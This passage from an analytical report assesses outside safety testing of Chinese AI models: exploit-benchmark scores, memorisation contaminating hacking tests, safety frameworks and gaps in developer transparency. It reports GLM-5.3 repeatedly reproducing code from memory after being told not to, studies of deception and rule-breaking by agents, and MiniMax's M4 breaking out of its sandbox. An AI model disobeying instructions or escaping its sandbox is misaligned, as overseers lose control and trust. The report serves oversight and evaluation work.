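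The gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's models differs between outside tests, possibly because the figures are for different Anthropic models. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. On ExploitBench, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4% and Anthropic's model 78.0%. If the 14% belongs to Mythos Preview, the model that Fasano and colleagues discuss, then CAISI's ExploitBench score for that model, 57.2%, is the better comparison, and GLM-5.3 is close behind on both tests. This is consistent with CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3.

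To stop GLM-5.3 from cheating, Z.ai limited its internet access and removed files where it might find answers, but neither step removes what the model remembers from training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. In some runs, though, the memory only supported a finding that the model had already reached, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. CyberGym uses known flaws in open-source projects, so memory may have helped every model in Z.ai's table.

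In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did and reached correct answers that way. Z.ai's model card has no figure for how often GLM-5.3 breaks rules, so this test is the best public evidence on the question. The question matters to ordinary customers too, since a company that told the model never to touch its payroll files would want to know how likely the model is to obey.

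### The thinner record for Alibaba and MiniMax

The closest match for Alibaba is *A Safety Report* (Ma et al.), which a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai posted in January 2026. The group looked for weaknesses in the safeguards of several companies' models, including under attack. The models included Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text. The results can't substitute for a test of Qwen4-Max, which came out ten months later. The project page lists no institution for four of the authors, so a reader concerned about ties to a developer would have to look those names up.

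Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, has done the broadest Chinese work on severe risks. Unlike the four developers, it has a public set of risk thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the Laboratory considers intolerable. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking.

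That was in July 2025, and a year later Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack. The Laboratory's February 2026 update uses harder hacking scenarios. It covers only hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, so a good result would not be evidence about biological weapons. Readers applying either report to a Qwen or MiniMax model should first check that its list of models includes the exact version. The same applies to *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests from researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

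Concordia AI helped the Laboratory write the framework behind these reports. Concordia calls itself independent, but in November 2026 five of its staff and three from Z.ai jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Readers can now also look there for the thresholds that Zhipu promised in Seoul. SaferAI's criticism that GLM-5.2 came without a safety framework predates the paper. Co-authorship by Z.ai employees does not commit the company to following the framework, and readers will need to keep the partnership in mind when Concordia comments on Z.ai in future.

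MiniMax has the least outside evidence. Semgrep, an American security company, included MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 Code in a test of whether models could find one common type of flaw in code. The test is useful to defenders, but it measures ability and doesn't cover refusals or what the model might do unasked. Press coverage also exaggerated the results. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic's Claude Mythos* claims that GLM-5.2 matched a Mythos-class model, but the scores it gives are for Claude Opus models. On CAISI's ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

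| Developer | Model | Outside testers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Academic and independent researchers | Weapons requests, hacking, misaligned behaviour |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI; Irregular; Agarwal | Mainly hacking |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | CAISI; SaferAI | Hacking, biology, safeguards |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | CAISI; Anthropic; Irregular | Hacking, safeguards, following instructions |
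| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL | Ma and colleagues | Safeguards for text and images |
| MiniMax | M3 | Semgrep | Finding flaws in code |

A short record of incidents doesn't show that these models are safe. The Straits Times reports that Reuters had counted at least 20 studies of deception, hidden failures and rule-breaking by agents built on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control. In December, MiniMax described M4 breaking out of its sandbox. No outside test had predicted this, and the public knows about it only because the company disclosed it.

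### What outsiders can't find out

Outside testers can observe what a model does but usually have to guess why. GLM-5.2 might comply with exploit tasks because Zhipu trained it to refuse only openly malicious requests, or because later training on long programming jobs weakened a broader tendency to refuse. These causes need different fixes, and only Zhipu has the training records that would show which one applies. Zhipu could also check how much of the code in Irregular's test was in GLM-5.3's training data, which Irregular had to infer from the model's transcripts.

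The developer also has the model months before anyone else. It can test early versions, notice that a dangerous skill is growing faster than expected and change the training. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after people had been downloading it for weeks, and the outside results on GLM-5.3 came out in September and October, after its August release. By then, a bad result was useful only for warning users and guiding the next release. The third-party reviews that MiniMax has promised for M4 could be more useful if the reviewers finish before the weights are released and MiniMax is willing to act on their findings.

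Outside tests also cannot show why a company considered a risk acceptable. Moonshot set a deadline of 27 July for releasing K3's weights a week before the two institutes published their assessment, and it met that deadline. It may have had good reasons, such as K3's failure to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks. But the assessment came out four days before the deadline, and Moonshot had no published threshold that would have required it to reconsider, even if K3 had succeeded in all 41.
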